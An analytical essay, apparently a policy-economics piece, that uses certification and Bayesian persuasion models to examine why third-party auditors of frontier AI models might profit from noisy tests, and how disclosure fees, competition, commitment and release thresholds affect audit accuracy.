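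Proposition 3 gives the exact solution when L and H are the only possible values. There is no testing fee, the disclosure fee is H − μ, and a share e^(−(μ − L)/(H − μ)) of assets fail with a score of L. The rest pass with scores between L + H − μ and H, and over that range G(s) = e^((s − H)/(H − μ)). When the values are 0 and 1 with equal odds, this is the test derived above.

Ali and colleagues state in their slides that the evaluator always charges for disclosure and sometimes also charges for the test. Short summaries of the result tend to describe the test as free, which is correct for assets with two possible values but not in general. Under Proposition 4, the testing fee is above zero whenever the distribution of values has a positive density that is log-concave, which roughly means that very high values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. Uniform and truncated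 normal distributions both qualify.

Such a contract can look different when the asset is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't work out this case, but its conditions imply a disclosure fee of about 0.24 and a testing fee of about 0.03. The least valuable 24 percent of assets share a failing score of about 0.12, and the most valuable 15 percent share a top score of about 0.92. The assets in between get noisy scores from roughly 0.36 to 0.67, which hide differences among them. This contract guarantees about 0.21, compared with about 0.17 for an accurate test with the best possible fees. None of the worst assets pass in this case, so whether a noisy test lets the worst cases through depends on how the possible values are distributed.

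The disclosure fee is never zero because charging one lets the evaluator guarantee itself more revenue. Without a disclosure fee, the evaluator can do no better than a pass/fail test with two scores, h and l. Let x = (μ − l)/(h − μ). The pass/fail test guarantees revenue of (h − μ) · x/(1 + x). If the evaluator instead adds noise to the same two scores to make an exponential test and charges for disclosure, it guarantees (h − μ)(1 − e^(−x)). This is larger because e^x > 1 + x for every positive x.

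Ali and colleagues also found that an evaluator could not raise its guarantee by selling several pieces of evidence and letting the owner choose which to disclose.

### How much does noise add?

The incentive can be calculated exactly in the two-value case. Let q be the chance that the asset is worth 1. The best noisy test guarantees (1 − q)(1 − e^(−q/(1 − q))), and an accurate test guarantees q(1 − q). Under the noisy test, the share of bad assets that pass is 1 − e^(−q/(1 − q))/(1 − q). These formulas come from the paper, and the figures in the table are new calculations from them.

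| Chance that the asset is good | Bad assets that pass | Passing assets that are bad | Guarantee, best noisy test | Guarantee, accurate test | Gain from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6% | 5% | 0.095 | 0.090 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 26% | 21% | 0.316 | 0.250 | 26% |
| 0.64 | 53% | 23% | 0.299 | 0.230 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 11% |

For assets with only two possible values, the gain peaks at just under 30 percent, when the chance of a good asset is about 0.64. This limit is also a new calculation. For the evenly spread asset above, the gain is about 25 percent. For other distributions, the paper's formula gives an upper limit on the guarantee but not on how far a noisy test can outperform an accurate one.

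Thirty percent more revenue at no extra cost would matter to any firm, but the gain is small relative to what the owner has at stake. It never exceeds about 7 percent of the difference in value between a good asset and a bad one. An evaluator that expected a reputation for vagueness to drive away a few clients might decide the gain was not worth it.

The information buyers lose is not proportional to the evaluator's gain. When nine assets in ten are good, noise adds only 11 percent to revenue, yet almost every bad asset passes. The disclosure fee is 0.1, so even a poor score is worth disclosing, and an accurate test already sells disclosure for 90 percent of assets. The evaluator can earn more only by selling disclosure for the other 10 percent, all of which are bad. When one asset in ten is good, the fee is 0.9, so only scores above 0.9 are worth disclosing. Very few bad assets can get such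 a score without making it misleading.

A new model from an established AI developer probably resembles the last row more than the first, because most customers expect it to be sound. In that row, customers learn almost nothing from a pass, since 10 percent of assets are bad both among those that pass and overall. They can still learn something from the scores, which run from 0.1 to 1, but only about 5 percent of assets score below 0.7. Even an asset that scores 0.7 is more likely to be good than bad, whereas an accurate test would have identified every bad one.

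The absolute fees are less realistic than these comparisons. At equal odds, the evaluator takes 63 percent of the asset's expected value, far more than any auditor could charge for examining a client's product. It can take this much because it has no rivals and the owner has no other way to convince buyers. Ali and colleagues note that when the asset has two possible values, a cautious evaluator can guarantee itself a smaller share of the surplus as the asset becomes more likely to be good. In the table, this share falls from 95 percent in the first row to 11 percent in the last.

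### Why a testing fee alone gives no reason for noise

Without a disclosure fee, the guarantee can be at most E[max(0, s − μ)], because the owner must test in every equilibrium. Noise can lower this amount but never raise it. The table shows the guarantees for the tests described above under both kinds of fee, again with equal odds of 0 and 1. Some of these guarantees are from the paper, and the others are new calculations.

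| Test | Assets that fail | Guarantee with only a disclosure fee | Guarantee with only a testing fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two passing scores (3/4 and 1) | 44% | 0.278 | 0.222 |
| Three passing scores (2/3, 5/6 and 1) | 42% | 0.289 | 0.211 |
| Exponential | 37% | 0.316 | 0.184 |

Each increase in noise raises revenue from disclosure fees and lowers revenue from testing fees. An evaluator that could not charge for disclosure would earn the most by returning to the accurate test. In the 2020 working version of their paper, Ali and colleagues explicitly attribute the noise to the evaluator's ability to charge for disclosure.

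Proposition 5 in the final paper extends this to any asset. An evaluator that can charge only a testing fee can reach its highest guarantee with a pass/fail test that separates above-average values from below-average ones. For the asset with evenly spread values, passing assets score 0.75, failing ones score 0.25, and the testing fee is just under 0.125. According to a footnote to the proof, any test earns the same amount if it never mixes values above the mean with values below it. An accurate test meets that condition, so an evaluator limited to testing fees earns no more from a crude test than from an accurate one.

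An evaluator paid a testing fee thus has no financial reason to make its test noisy, but it has no financial reason to report detailed results either. It would earn the same fee for reporting "above average" as for reporting the exact value, so if the accurate test costs no more to run, it should not resist a client or regulator that asks for the exact value.

Proposition 6 covers the opposite restriction, in which the evaluator may use only pass/fail tests but may charge either fee. The best test again separates above-average from below-average values, and a testing fee alone is enough to maximize profit. The evaluator loses whatever it gains from a disclosure fee because it has to lower the testing fee. The extra profit therefore requires both a disclosure fee and a test with more than two scores, which is the economic case for banning disclosure fees.

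Any payment that the client can avoid by keeping the result to itself works as a disclosure fee, whatever the contract calls it. Examples include a final instalment due only when the client publishes the report, or a charge for using the evaluator's name or seal in advertising.

### When precision costs money

So far, testing has been free for the evaluator, but in practice a more precise test needs more trials, more expert time or deeper access. Proposition 7 allows for this by assuming that making a test less informative never makes it more expensive. At least one of the best contracts then still uses a step-exponential-step test, and all of them still include a disclosure fee. If less informative tests are strictly cheaper, all of the best contracts use a step-exponential-step test.

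Costs also weaken the protection that a testing fee provides. Suppose the accurate test costs 0.05 to run and the test with two passing scores costs 0.01. With disclosure fees, the noisier test earns a profit of 0.268 and the accurate one 0.20, so the gap widens from 0.028 to 0.068. With only a testing fee, the noisier test earns 0.212 and the accurate one 0.20. The evaluator now prefers the noisier test under either fee, but with only a testing fee it does so to save on work that the client's payment doesn't reward. Banning disclosure fees would not change that, so the client or a regulator would have to specify how precise the test must be.

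### Does the link between fees and noise hold in other models?

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, studied a seller who, like the owner here, doesn't know the quality of a good before the test. Their certifier charges a single upfront fee, and they assume the equilibrium that is best for the certifier. It chooses the test the seller would pay most for. If one available test is more informative than all the others, the seller would pay at least as much for it as for any other. This fits the finding that upfront fees give no reason to add noise.

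However, Asseyer and Weksler also found that the most precise test may not leave buyers best informed. In their model, certifying a good costs the certifier something, and a seller can keep the good instead of selling it. The certifier charges so much for a precise test that only some sellers buy it, and those with bad results can withhold them because buyers can't tell them from sellers who never tested. A regulator who wants buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test, such as one that gives all the lowest-quality goods the same grade. The certifier would then set a lower fee, and every seller would test and disclose the result, so buyers would see a grade for every good, though each grade would reveal less.

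A testing fee also doesn't guarantee an accurate test when sellers can choose how much effort to put into quality. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) discusses certifiers that charge a fixed testing fee in this setting. It describes work by Albano and Lizzeri in which a monopoly certifier does best by revealing quality only some of the time and otherwise giving everyone nearly the same uninformative grade. Later work by Xiao found that a noisy test remains best for a certifier that cares enough about fee revenue, and that sellers then produce lower quality than they would if buyers had full information.

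The link can reverse if the seller already knows the quality. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, compared flat upfront fees with fees that depend on which certificate the seller receives. They found that a certifier can earn the same profit either way, because it can make up for a restriction on its fees by changing what it reveals. It can reveal everything if its fees depend on the certificate, but it has to mix high and low qualities if it charges a flat fee.

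Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0, 0.5 or 1, its owner knows which, and buyers pay nothing for an uncertified asset. A certifier that can vary its fee reveals the exact value and charges a fee equal to it, so it collects 0.5 on average. With a flat fee and an accurate test, it can collect at most 1/3 on average, because an owner whose asset is worth 0.5 won't pay more than 0.5, and an owner whose asset is worth 0 won't pay anything. If the certifier instead gives assets worth 0 and 1 the same certificate, every certified asset sells for 0.5. All three kinds of owner are then willing to pay a flat fee of 0.5, and buyers learn nothing.

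The contingent fees in this example differ from the disclosure fee in Ali and colleagues' model, which is the same for every score. Still, the example shows that switching to a flat fee can make certificates either less or more informative, depending largely on how much the seller knows before the test begins.

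## What if the developer already knows its model, or evaluators compete?

A developer tests a frontier model extensively before any outsider sees it, and has incident reports and transcripts that an evaluator may never receive. Ali and colleagues, however, assume that an asset's owner starts out knowing no more than the buyers. They defend this assumption for markets in which the asset is hard for anyone to assess, such as mortgage-backed securities, which even rating agencies find hard to rate. Frontier models partly fit that description. A developer knows how its model scored on its own tests, but may not know how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, or what a skilled attacker could get out of it in a month.

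### What the developer knows

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a seller who knows the quality of its product exactly. A monopoly certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal. A seller who takes the test cannot hide the result, so buyers can tell who has taken it. Lizzeri found that the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it still captures a large share of the surplus.

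Suppose an asset's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its owner knows it. With an accurate test, the certifier's best flat fee is 0.25. An owner whose asset is worth 0.5 then keeps 0.25 after certification, which is also the average value of the uncertified assets, so only owners of assets worth more than 0.5 pay for certification. The certifier earns 0.125 on average. Now suppose the certificate shows only that the owner paid for it, so buyers learn nothing about the asset's value. Certified assets will sell for the average value, 0.5, if every owner gets certified. Every owner will pay up to that amount if buyers treat uncertified assets as worthless. The certifier can then earn 0.5, four times what it earned with the accurate test.

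As in Pollrich and Strausz' model, a flat fee gives the certifier a reason to mix good assets with bad ones. This incentive exists even without a disclosure fee or a right to hide results, the two features that make noise profitable in Ali and colleagues' model. Banning disclosure fees would therefore not remove it.

However, if buyers expect no owner to purchase the blank certificate, an uncertified asset sells for 0.5 and no owner has a reason to pay for one. *Robust Pricing for Quality Disclosure* (Gan and Li, 2024) combines an informed seller with an intermediary that, like Ali and colleagues' evaluator, plans for the worst equilibrium. The intermediary has more freedom over prices than that evaluator because it can charge different fees for different qualities and can sell a partial chance of disclosure or, equivalently, set its fee at random.

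Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the intermediary randomly charges half of the owners a disclosure fee just under 1/2 and the other half a fee just under 2/3. Buyers know this split but not which fee a particular owner faces. An owner with a good asset and the lower fee gains by disclosing even if buyers expect nobody to disclose. Buyers can work this out, so they infer that an undisclosed asset has a one-in-three chance of being good and pay 1/3 for it. At that price, an owner with a good asset and the higher fee also gains by disclosing. The intermediary collects an average of about 7/12 on each good asset, or about 0.292 per asset, counting good and bad, compared with 0.25 from a single fee.

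A finer spread of fees, from 1/2 up to 1, raises the guarantee to half the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.347, compared with 0.316 from the best noisy test. If the chance of a good asset is q, the guarantee is (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − q)). When nine assets in ten are good, this gives 0.230, more than twice the 0.100 that a noisy test can guarantee.

Gan and Li show that an intermediary with this much freedom would choose perfectly accurate evidence. If it can set only one fixed price for disclosing each quality, perfect accuracy is no longer its best choice. Noise in Ali and colleagues' model is therefore a less effective substitute for flexible pricing.

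AI evaluators negotiate with one client at a time, so they could tailor their fees. But Gan and Li's argument requires buyers to know the range of fees, and the terms of these contracts are mostly private. A fee that rises with the score would also look like a payment for good scores. An evaluator that avoids such fees to protect its reputation is left with rigid pricing, under which noise is profitable.

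*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* describes another way noise can increase sales to informed sellers. A firm that knows its own value can pay to send buyers a verified message, which reaches them with random error. The error helps the firm with the least to gain, because buyers may mistake that firm for a better one.

A simplified version uses the evenly spread asset. Suppose the certificate reveals the exact value half the time, and otherwise buyers learn only that the owner bought a certificate. If buyers expect only owners above some cutoff to buy certificates, then at any fee below 0.25, owners at the cutoff or slightly below it also gain by buying one. No cutoff above zero can therefore last, so in equilibrium every owner buys a certificate. By charging just under 0.25, the certifier earns almost 0.25, twice what the accurate test earned at the same fee, and buyers still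 learn the exact value half the time.

In the original model, values and errors follow normal distributions, and all firms disclose when the cost and the typical error both equal one standard deviation of firm value. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* offers this as an explanation of why ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, can be noisy, expensive and widely bought yet still move share prices. Unlike Ali and colleagues' owner, the firm commits to disclosure before it knows what buyers will see, so it can't withhold a disappointing result. The main analysis takes the amount of noise as given, so it is stronger evidence that noisy audits could sell than that evaluators would choose to make them noisy.

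An evaluator with no interest in profit might also grade in broad bands. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) studies a certifier that wants to inform the public as fully as possible but relies on sellers to volunteer. Suppose certification costs an owner 0.2 and the certifier reports exact values. Owners of assets worth less than 0.4 then stay away, and buyers can't tell those assets apart. If the certifier instead gives every asset worth 0.2 to 0.4 the same grade, the owners of those assets become just willing to take part, and only owners of assets worth less than 0.2 stay away. Buyers learn more from the coarser scale because they can now tell these two groups apart. A nonprofit may report in broad bands for this reason, though the reason applies only where developers can refuse to take part.

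When a seller can also improve quality, theory no longer predicts how precise a certifier's grades will be. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier can reach its best outcome in many ways, including the noisy grades described earlier and full disclosure. In their model, sellers provide better quality than they would without a certifier, but lower quality than if buyers were fully informed.

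Charging customers for audits, rather than developers, would not obviously solve the problem. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compared certification paid for by buyers with certification paid for by sellers who know the quality of their goods. Buyers are most willing to pay for an inspection when they are most unsure about quality, so a certifier that sells to them profits from keeping quality uncertain. Sellers buy certificates to show that their goods are better than others, which makes the market more transparent. The certifier also earns more by selling to sellers than to buyers.

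A developer with partial knowledge of its model falls between these cases. Asseyer and Weksler describe work by Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2009) in which the seller is partly informed and the certifier has a perfect test. The certifier can charge both a testing fee and a disclosure fee that depends on the test result. It takes the entire surplus, so adding noise could not earn it more. This outcome requires fees that vary with the score, as in Gan and Li's model. With a uniform fee, a developer's private knowledge mostly gives more reason to expect imprecise audits.

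### Several evaluators

The market already includes METR, SecureBio, Accenture and the accredited assurance firms, so a model with a monopoly evaluator describes it poorly. Competition could make their audits worse if developers can choose among finished results. Economists call this kind of choosing ratings shopping, after the practice of asking several credit rating agencies for a preliminary rating and publishing the best one.

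The noisy test from the first section gives a score of 80 to four in five sound models and one in five flawed models, and a score of 20 to the rest. Half of all models are sound. If several evaluators run this test independently and the developer publishes only the best score, the numbers change as follows.

| Evaluators consulted | Flawed models that can show an 80 | True average value of models showing an 80 |
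|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80 |
| 2 | 36% | 73 |
| 3 | 49% | 67 |

Every evaluator is honest and every individual score is right on average, but the published scores are inflated. In the last row, a buyer who doesn't suspect shopping overpays by 13. If the tests were accurate, the evaluators would never disagree and the developer would gain nothing by consulting a second one.

Ali and colleagues cite several models that develop this idea. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that investors don't account for selective disclosure, and find that ratings shopping inflates ratings most when assets are complex enough for honest agencies to disagree. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) also model agencies that may inflate their own ratings to win business. They find that competition can reduce efficiency because it makes shopping easier, and that inflation is more likely in booms, when more investors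 accept ratings without question.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) consider certifiers with different standards. Under some conditions, a seller applies first to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then tries an easier one if rejected. An evaluator paid only on publication could profit from going second, since a noisy test would pass some models its stricter rival had failed.

Developers of frontier models seem well placed to shop for favorable evaluations, because the methods are young and competent teams can reach different results. But shopping is profitable only if buyers don't correct for it. Once buyers allow for the selection, the developer again sells for the true average value and pays for the extra tests itself. A procurement department or an insurer might learn to make this correction, but members of the public probably wouldn't.

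Competition can also have the opposite effect. Lizzeri found that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn about an asset's value. In the blank certificate example, an owner whose asset is worth 0.9 pays 0.5 for the certificate, sells for 0.5 and keeps nothing. If a rival offered an accurate test for 0.3, that owner would keep 0.6. As owners of the best assets switch, buyers pay less for assets with the blank certificate, which gives owners of the next-best assets a reason to switch too.

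Something similar can happen when the owner is uninformed, as long as buyers expect more than one report. Suppose one evaluator sells the three-score test described earlier, with scores of 0, 3/4 and 1, and another offers an accurate test for free. An owner with a good asset could prove it at no charge, so if the owner publishes only a 3/4, buyers conclude that the accurate test went badly and pay nothing. The market for the noisy score then collapses.

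Even two noisy reports are useful if buyers insist on seeing both. In the example of the sound and flawed models, two scores of 80 imply a value of 94, two scores of 20 imply a value of 6, and one score of each leaves the value at 50.

Whether competition improves AI audits therefore depends on whether customers come to expect several reports. The December commitments require each developer to hire one external auditor, so a customer who sees a single report has no reason to think a second is missing. A rival evaluator also cannot produce a second report unless the developer grants it access. Preliminary results in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* suggest that competing intermediaries may also raise the cost of disclosure and reduce how much firms disclose.

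Developers also compete, which could give them their own reasons to prefer noise. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) models two sellers who know their own quality and compete on price. Each seller's profit depends on how much buyers prefer its product to the other. If an accurate test shows that both products are equally good, price competition removes the profit. A noisy test might give equal products different scores, but it also narrows the apparent gap between unequal ones.

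When buyers care only about average quality, the narrowing matters more. Suppose each product is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 and both sellers must publish. Under either test, the scores differ half the time, by 1 if the test is accurate and by 0.6 if it is noisy and gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The sellers' combined profit therefore averages 0.5 with the accurate test and 0.3 with the noisy one. Shapiro and Vu prove that accurate certification is always more profitable with such buyers, but noisy certification can be more profitable if buyers are loss-averse, meaning that they suffer an extra loss when a product falls short of their expectations.

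In their laboratory experiments, sellers earned more with noisy certification. The advantage was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged only from 80 to 100. Leading AI models may resemble the narrower range, which would give their developers a shared interest in scores that make similar models look different. However, the sellers bought certificates produced by a fixed technology, so the results suggest what sellers might want from a test but don't show what an evaluator would offer.

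### When the developer picks the test

In Ali and colleagues' paper, the evaluator makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which few AI evaluators can do. A handful of developers decide who may examine the most capable models, on what terms and for how long, and an evaluator that rejects the terms may have nothing to evaluate. It is at least as realistic to assume that the developer chooses the test.

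DeMarzo and colleagues analysed that case. Their seller doesn't know the asset's quality, picks a test in private and decides whether to disclose the result. Each test sometimes produces no usable result, so a seller who discloses nothing may have no result to disclose. The seller chooses a precise test, even though one might expect a vague one.

Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal odds and any test fails to produce a result one time in five. If buyers expect the owner to use the noisy test, which scores 0.8 or 0.2, they pay 0.3 for an asset with no disclosed score. The owner can then secretly take an accurate test instead. Two times in five it yields a score of 1, which the owner discloses. Otherwise the owner discloses nothing and sells for 0.3. The average price is 0.58, compared with 0.5 with the noisy test. Buyers can foresee this, so they expect the accurate test and pay only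 1/6 for an asset with no disclosed score. The owner then gains nothing by switching tests.

Under the general rule that DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle, the seller ends up with the test and disclosure policy that make an asset worth the least when no result is disclosed. More accurate and more reliable tests lower that value further, so a seller with full control over the design has no reason to add noise.

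A pass/fail test is enough for this seller, however, as it was for DeMarzo and colleagues' certifier, and the pass mark is too low. For an asset whose value is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the minimum principle gives a pass mark of about 0.31 if one test in five fails to produce a result, and 0.12 if only one in fifty does. A pass means less as testing becomes more reliable, because buyers grow so suspicious of sellers who report no result that even poor assets are worth certifying.

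A monopoly certifier sets a higher mark than sellers would choose. In one of DeMarzo and colleagues' numerical examples, the mark rises from 43.9 to 46.6 on a scale of 100, while the share of sellers who take the test falls from 47 to 30 percent. They also show that a regulator could make prices more informative and reduce spending on tests by raising the mark above the one sellers choose.

A developer that volunteers for an unusually tough evaluation may reveal, before the result arrives, that it already has good news about its model. DeMarzo and colleagues sketch a case in which the seller has some private information. In the equilibria where buyers can tell sellers with good news from the rest, those with good news choose a harder test that the others would not want to take.

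The seller's preference for accuracy also depends on choosing the test in secret. If buyers could see which test the seller had chosen even when no result appeared, the seller would be indifferent among tests and would skip testing if it cost anything. An AI developer's choice is only partly visible, because announcing an evaluator's name doesn't reveal how the evaluator will test. Convenience and confidentiality can decide the visible part, such as which organisation to invite.

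A developer that can take its business elsewhere will also push the fee towards the evaluator's costs. This reduces the evaluator's profit, including the profit from noise, which is at most about 30 percent of a monopolist's revenue when an asset can only be good or bad. When developers have this bargaining power, an easy test is a more likely problem than a deliberately noisy one.

### Can an evaluator commit to its test?

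In all these models, the certifier can announce a test and then carry it out. An AI evaluator would find it hard to prove that it ran the test it announced. It can't publish its questions in advance without letting the developer train on them, and it often has to change its methods when a new model arrives. Outsiders can't repeat the test without access to the developer's AI model, and the developer may have a right to redact the details they would need to check it.

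An evaluator that relies on disclosure fees has a reason to depart from the test it announced. In the example with equal odds, the best noisy test fails 37 percent of assets, and the evaluator loses a fee of almost 0.5 on each failure, so after seeing one it would earn more by reporting a pass. Buyers who expect this won't pay more for an asset because it passed, and the evaluator can no longer charge the fee. Collecting a testing fee in advance removes the immediate reason to misreport, though the evaluator may still want to please a client who could return.

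An accurate test is easier to police than a noisy one, because a single bad asset with a pass proves that something went wrong. Under the best noisy test, 21 percent of passing assets are bad by design. If the evaluator secretly passed 43 percent of bad assets instead of the announced 26 percent, 30 percent of passing assets would be bad. An observer would need to learn the true quality of roughly 80 passing assets to tell this from bad luck. Frontier developers release too few models for that to be practical, so noise that was originally an honest design choice can later hide inflated results.

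Publishing the test design in advance would help outsiders check it, but wouldn't necessarily make it stricter. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared sellers who choose a test openly with sellers who choose in secret, when each member of the audience accepts or rejects the product according to a private standard. If tests often fail to produce evidence, both use a pass/fail test, but sellers who choose openly set a lower pass mark, and this gap closes as tests become more reliable.

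The usual answer to doubts about commitment is that an evaluator caught inflating scores will lose repeat business. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined this argument for credit rating agencies and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency inflates some ratings, and it may build a reputation for honesty in order to exploit it later.

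An evaluator with more clients has more to lose by giving an undeserved pass. Suppose it has n equally valuable clients, and one will leave for good unless it gets such a pass. If the evaluator refuses, it loses that client, but if it agrees, it risks losing all n if the truth comes out. Refusing is in its interest only if the chance of exposure is greater than 1/n. That threshold is about 17 percent for an evaluator with six clients and under 2 percent for one with 60. An evaluator with a single client is never better off refusing, however likely exposure is.

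An auditor's income from other work has the same effect as more clients, provided that a scandal would put that income at risk. This favours a large firm such as Accenture over a specialist that depends on AI audits, but a consultancy's other clients might not care much about one bad model evaluation. Donations protect METR from losing a fee but not from losing access to a frontier developer, and that access may be worth as much to a research organisation as a paying client.

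Reputation is also better at making an evaluator run the test it promised than at making it promise a better one. An evaluator that announces a noisy test, runs it as described and reports every score correctly has kept its word. It loses business only if buyers decide its reports are useless, and a report can be useful enough to sell even if the test passes many bad models.

The table compares these predictions with the original one.

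| Assumption | Prediction on noise | Prediction on fees |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed owner, one cautious evaluator (Ali and colleagues) | Deliberate noise | Always a disclosure fee, sometimes a testing fee |
| Informed owner who cannot hide the result (Lizzeri) | Almost nothing revealed | One high flat fee |
| Informed owner, cautious evaluator with flexible prices (Gan and Li) | Accurate test | Fees that vary by quality and are partly random |
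| Informed owner, buyers receive results with error (*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*) | Noise increases sales but some information survives | High fees remain possible |
| Several evaluators, trusting buyers | Noisy tests encourage shopping, which inflates published scores | Payment on publication rewards easier tests |
| Several evaluators, buyers expect several reports | Pressure towards accuracy | Lower fees |
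| Two competing sellers (Shapiro and Vu) | Sellers prefer accuracy unless buyers are loss-averse | Fee taken as given |
| Developer chooses the test in secret (DeMarzo and colleagues) | No deliberate noise, but a pass/fail test with a low mark | Close to the cost of testing |
| Evaluator cannot commit to its test | Inflated scores, which noise makes harder to detect | Disclosure fees increase the temptation |
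| Evaluator depends on a few repeat clients | Inflation unless exposure is likely | Income from other work helps |

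## What if the audit decides whether a model may be released?

In Ali and colleagues' model, the owner sells the asset whatever the result of the noisy test, so the result changes only the price. When a bad asset passes, buyers as a group lose nothing, because the price already allows for that possibility.

A frontier audit can also change what people do. A hospital may connect a model to its patient records because of a good report, or a government may let a release go ahead. If the model is unsafe, some of the harm falls on people who never saw the report, and a lower price for the model does not compensate them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that outsiders bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise them. That harm could be large. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, deals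 with risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

Ali and colleagues left decisions of this kind out of their model, so the evaluator's incentive has to be worked out again.

### Who makes the decision?

In the United States, developers can release a model without an outsider's approval. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can check.

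The federal government has nevertheless stopped a model after release. On 12 June 2026, an export control directive suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide after another company found a way around its safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explanation. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes this episode and argues for mandatory vetting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model. But Sexton notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to judge before launch whether to block a model.

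Other proposals go further. US Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. These assessments would take place every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The state's House version lacks the provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

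A developer's board, a large customer or an insurer can also say no to a release. Their response to a missing report is what matters for the evaluator. A release that needs approval can't go ahead without a report, but it can if the government steps in only on evidence of danger.

### A release threshold

The following calculation is new. Suppose an AI model is either safe or unsafe, and everyone believes it is safe with probability m. The developer earns V if, after the audit, the audience believes the model is safe with probability at least q, the release threshold, and earns nothing otherwise. As before, the developer doesn't know whether the model is safe, can hide a result but not forge one, and may owe a testing fee t and a disclosure fee d. A score is now the probability that the model is safe, given its test result.

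Suppose m is below q, so that the audience needs persuading. Silence can never clear the threshold, so a silent developer earns nothing in any equilibrium. If silence did clear it, the developer would keep quiet about every failing score and would disclose, at most, models that score q or more. The silent models would then be no safer than the average model, and the average is below q.

Write P for the chance that the test produces a score of at least q. By taking the test, the developer gains

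P(V − d) − t

on average. If this is positive, the developer always takes the test and discloses every pass. The evaluator collects t + dP, which can come as close to PV as it likes, so it wants a test with the highest possible P.

The scores must average m. If a share P of models score at least q, they contribute at least Pq to that average, so P cannot exceed m/q. The evaluator reaches this limit by passing every safe model and adding unsafe ones until safe models make up only a share q of those that pass.

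Suppose there are 38 models, 19 of them safe, and the audience demands 95 percent confidence. An accurate test passes the 19 safe models. The most profitable test passes those and one unsafe model, because 19 out of 20 is exactly 95 percent. The evaluator's revenue per model rises from 0.5V to about 0.526V. In general, the share of unsafe models that pass is

m(1 − q) / (q(1 − m))

which is 5.3 percent here. If nine models in ten are safe and the audience demands 99 percent confidence, it is 9.1 percent. In that case, 99 safe models and one unsafe one pass out of 110, of which 11 are unsafe.

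Noise raises the evaluator's revenue by a factor of 1/q, where q is the threshold, whatever the prior. The gain is 5.3 percent at a threshold of 95 percent and 1 percent at a threshold of 99 percent, well below the gain of up to 30 percent in the two-value asset market. A firm with a reputation to protect might not think 1 percent worth the trouble. The evaluator still has an incentive to add noise when the audit informs a decision rather than a price, but that incentive weakens as the threshold rises.

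### The prosecutor and the judge

The most profitable test here has the same form as the prosecutor's best investigation in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In that example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the outcome honestly.

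A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict them. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of all defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. The formulas above give the same numbers, since 0.3/0.5 is 0.6 and the share of innocent people convicted is 3/7.

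*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) calls problems of this kind belief-threshold games, in which an audience keeps to a safe default until it is confident enough to leave it. Drug approval fits the same pattern, and *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) uses the example of a drug company seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

Unlike the prosecutor, who has to report everything, a developer can hide a bad audit. According to a review by Kamenica (2019), this doesn't change the outcome if the sender publicly chooses what to find out and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal.

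The most profitable audit shares two features with the prosecutor's investigation. Whenever the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, and when she convicts, she is only just confident enough to do so. Similarly, every model that fails the audit is unsafe, and if the audience requires 95 percent confidence that a model is safe, a model that passes has exactly a 95 percent chance of being safe.

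The errors therefore run in one direction, unlike those of most honest imprecision. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still "notoriously difficult to construct", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), but a test that is merely unreliable will also fail some safe models. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) considers tests that err equally often in both directions. With 20 safe and 20 unsafe models, such a test with 95 percent accuracy passes 19 safe models and one unsafe one. A perfectly accurate test also passes 20, so the evaluator gains nothing from this kind of error when safe and unsafe models are equally common. A long record of false passes with no false alarms would be more suspicious than a record of both.

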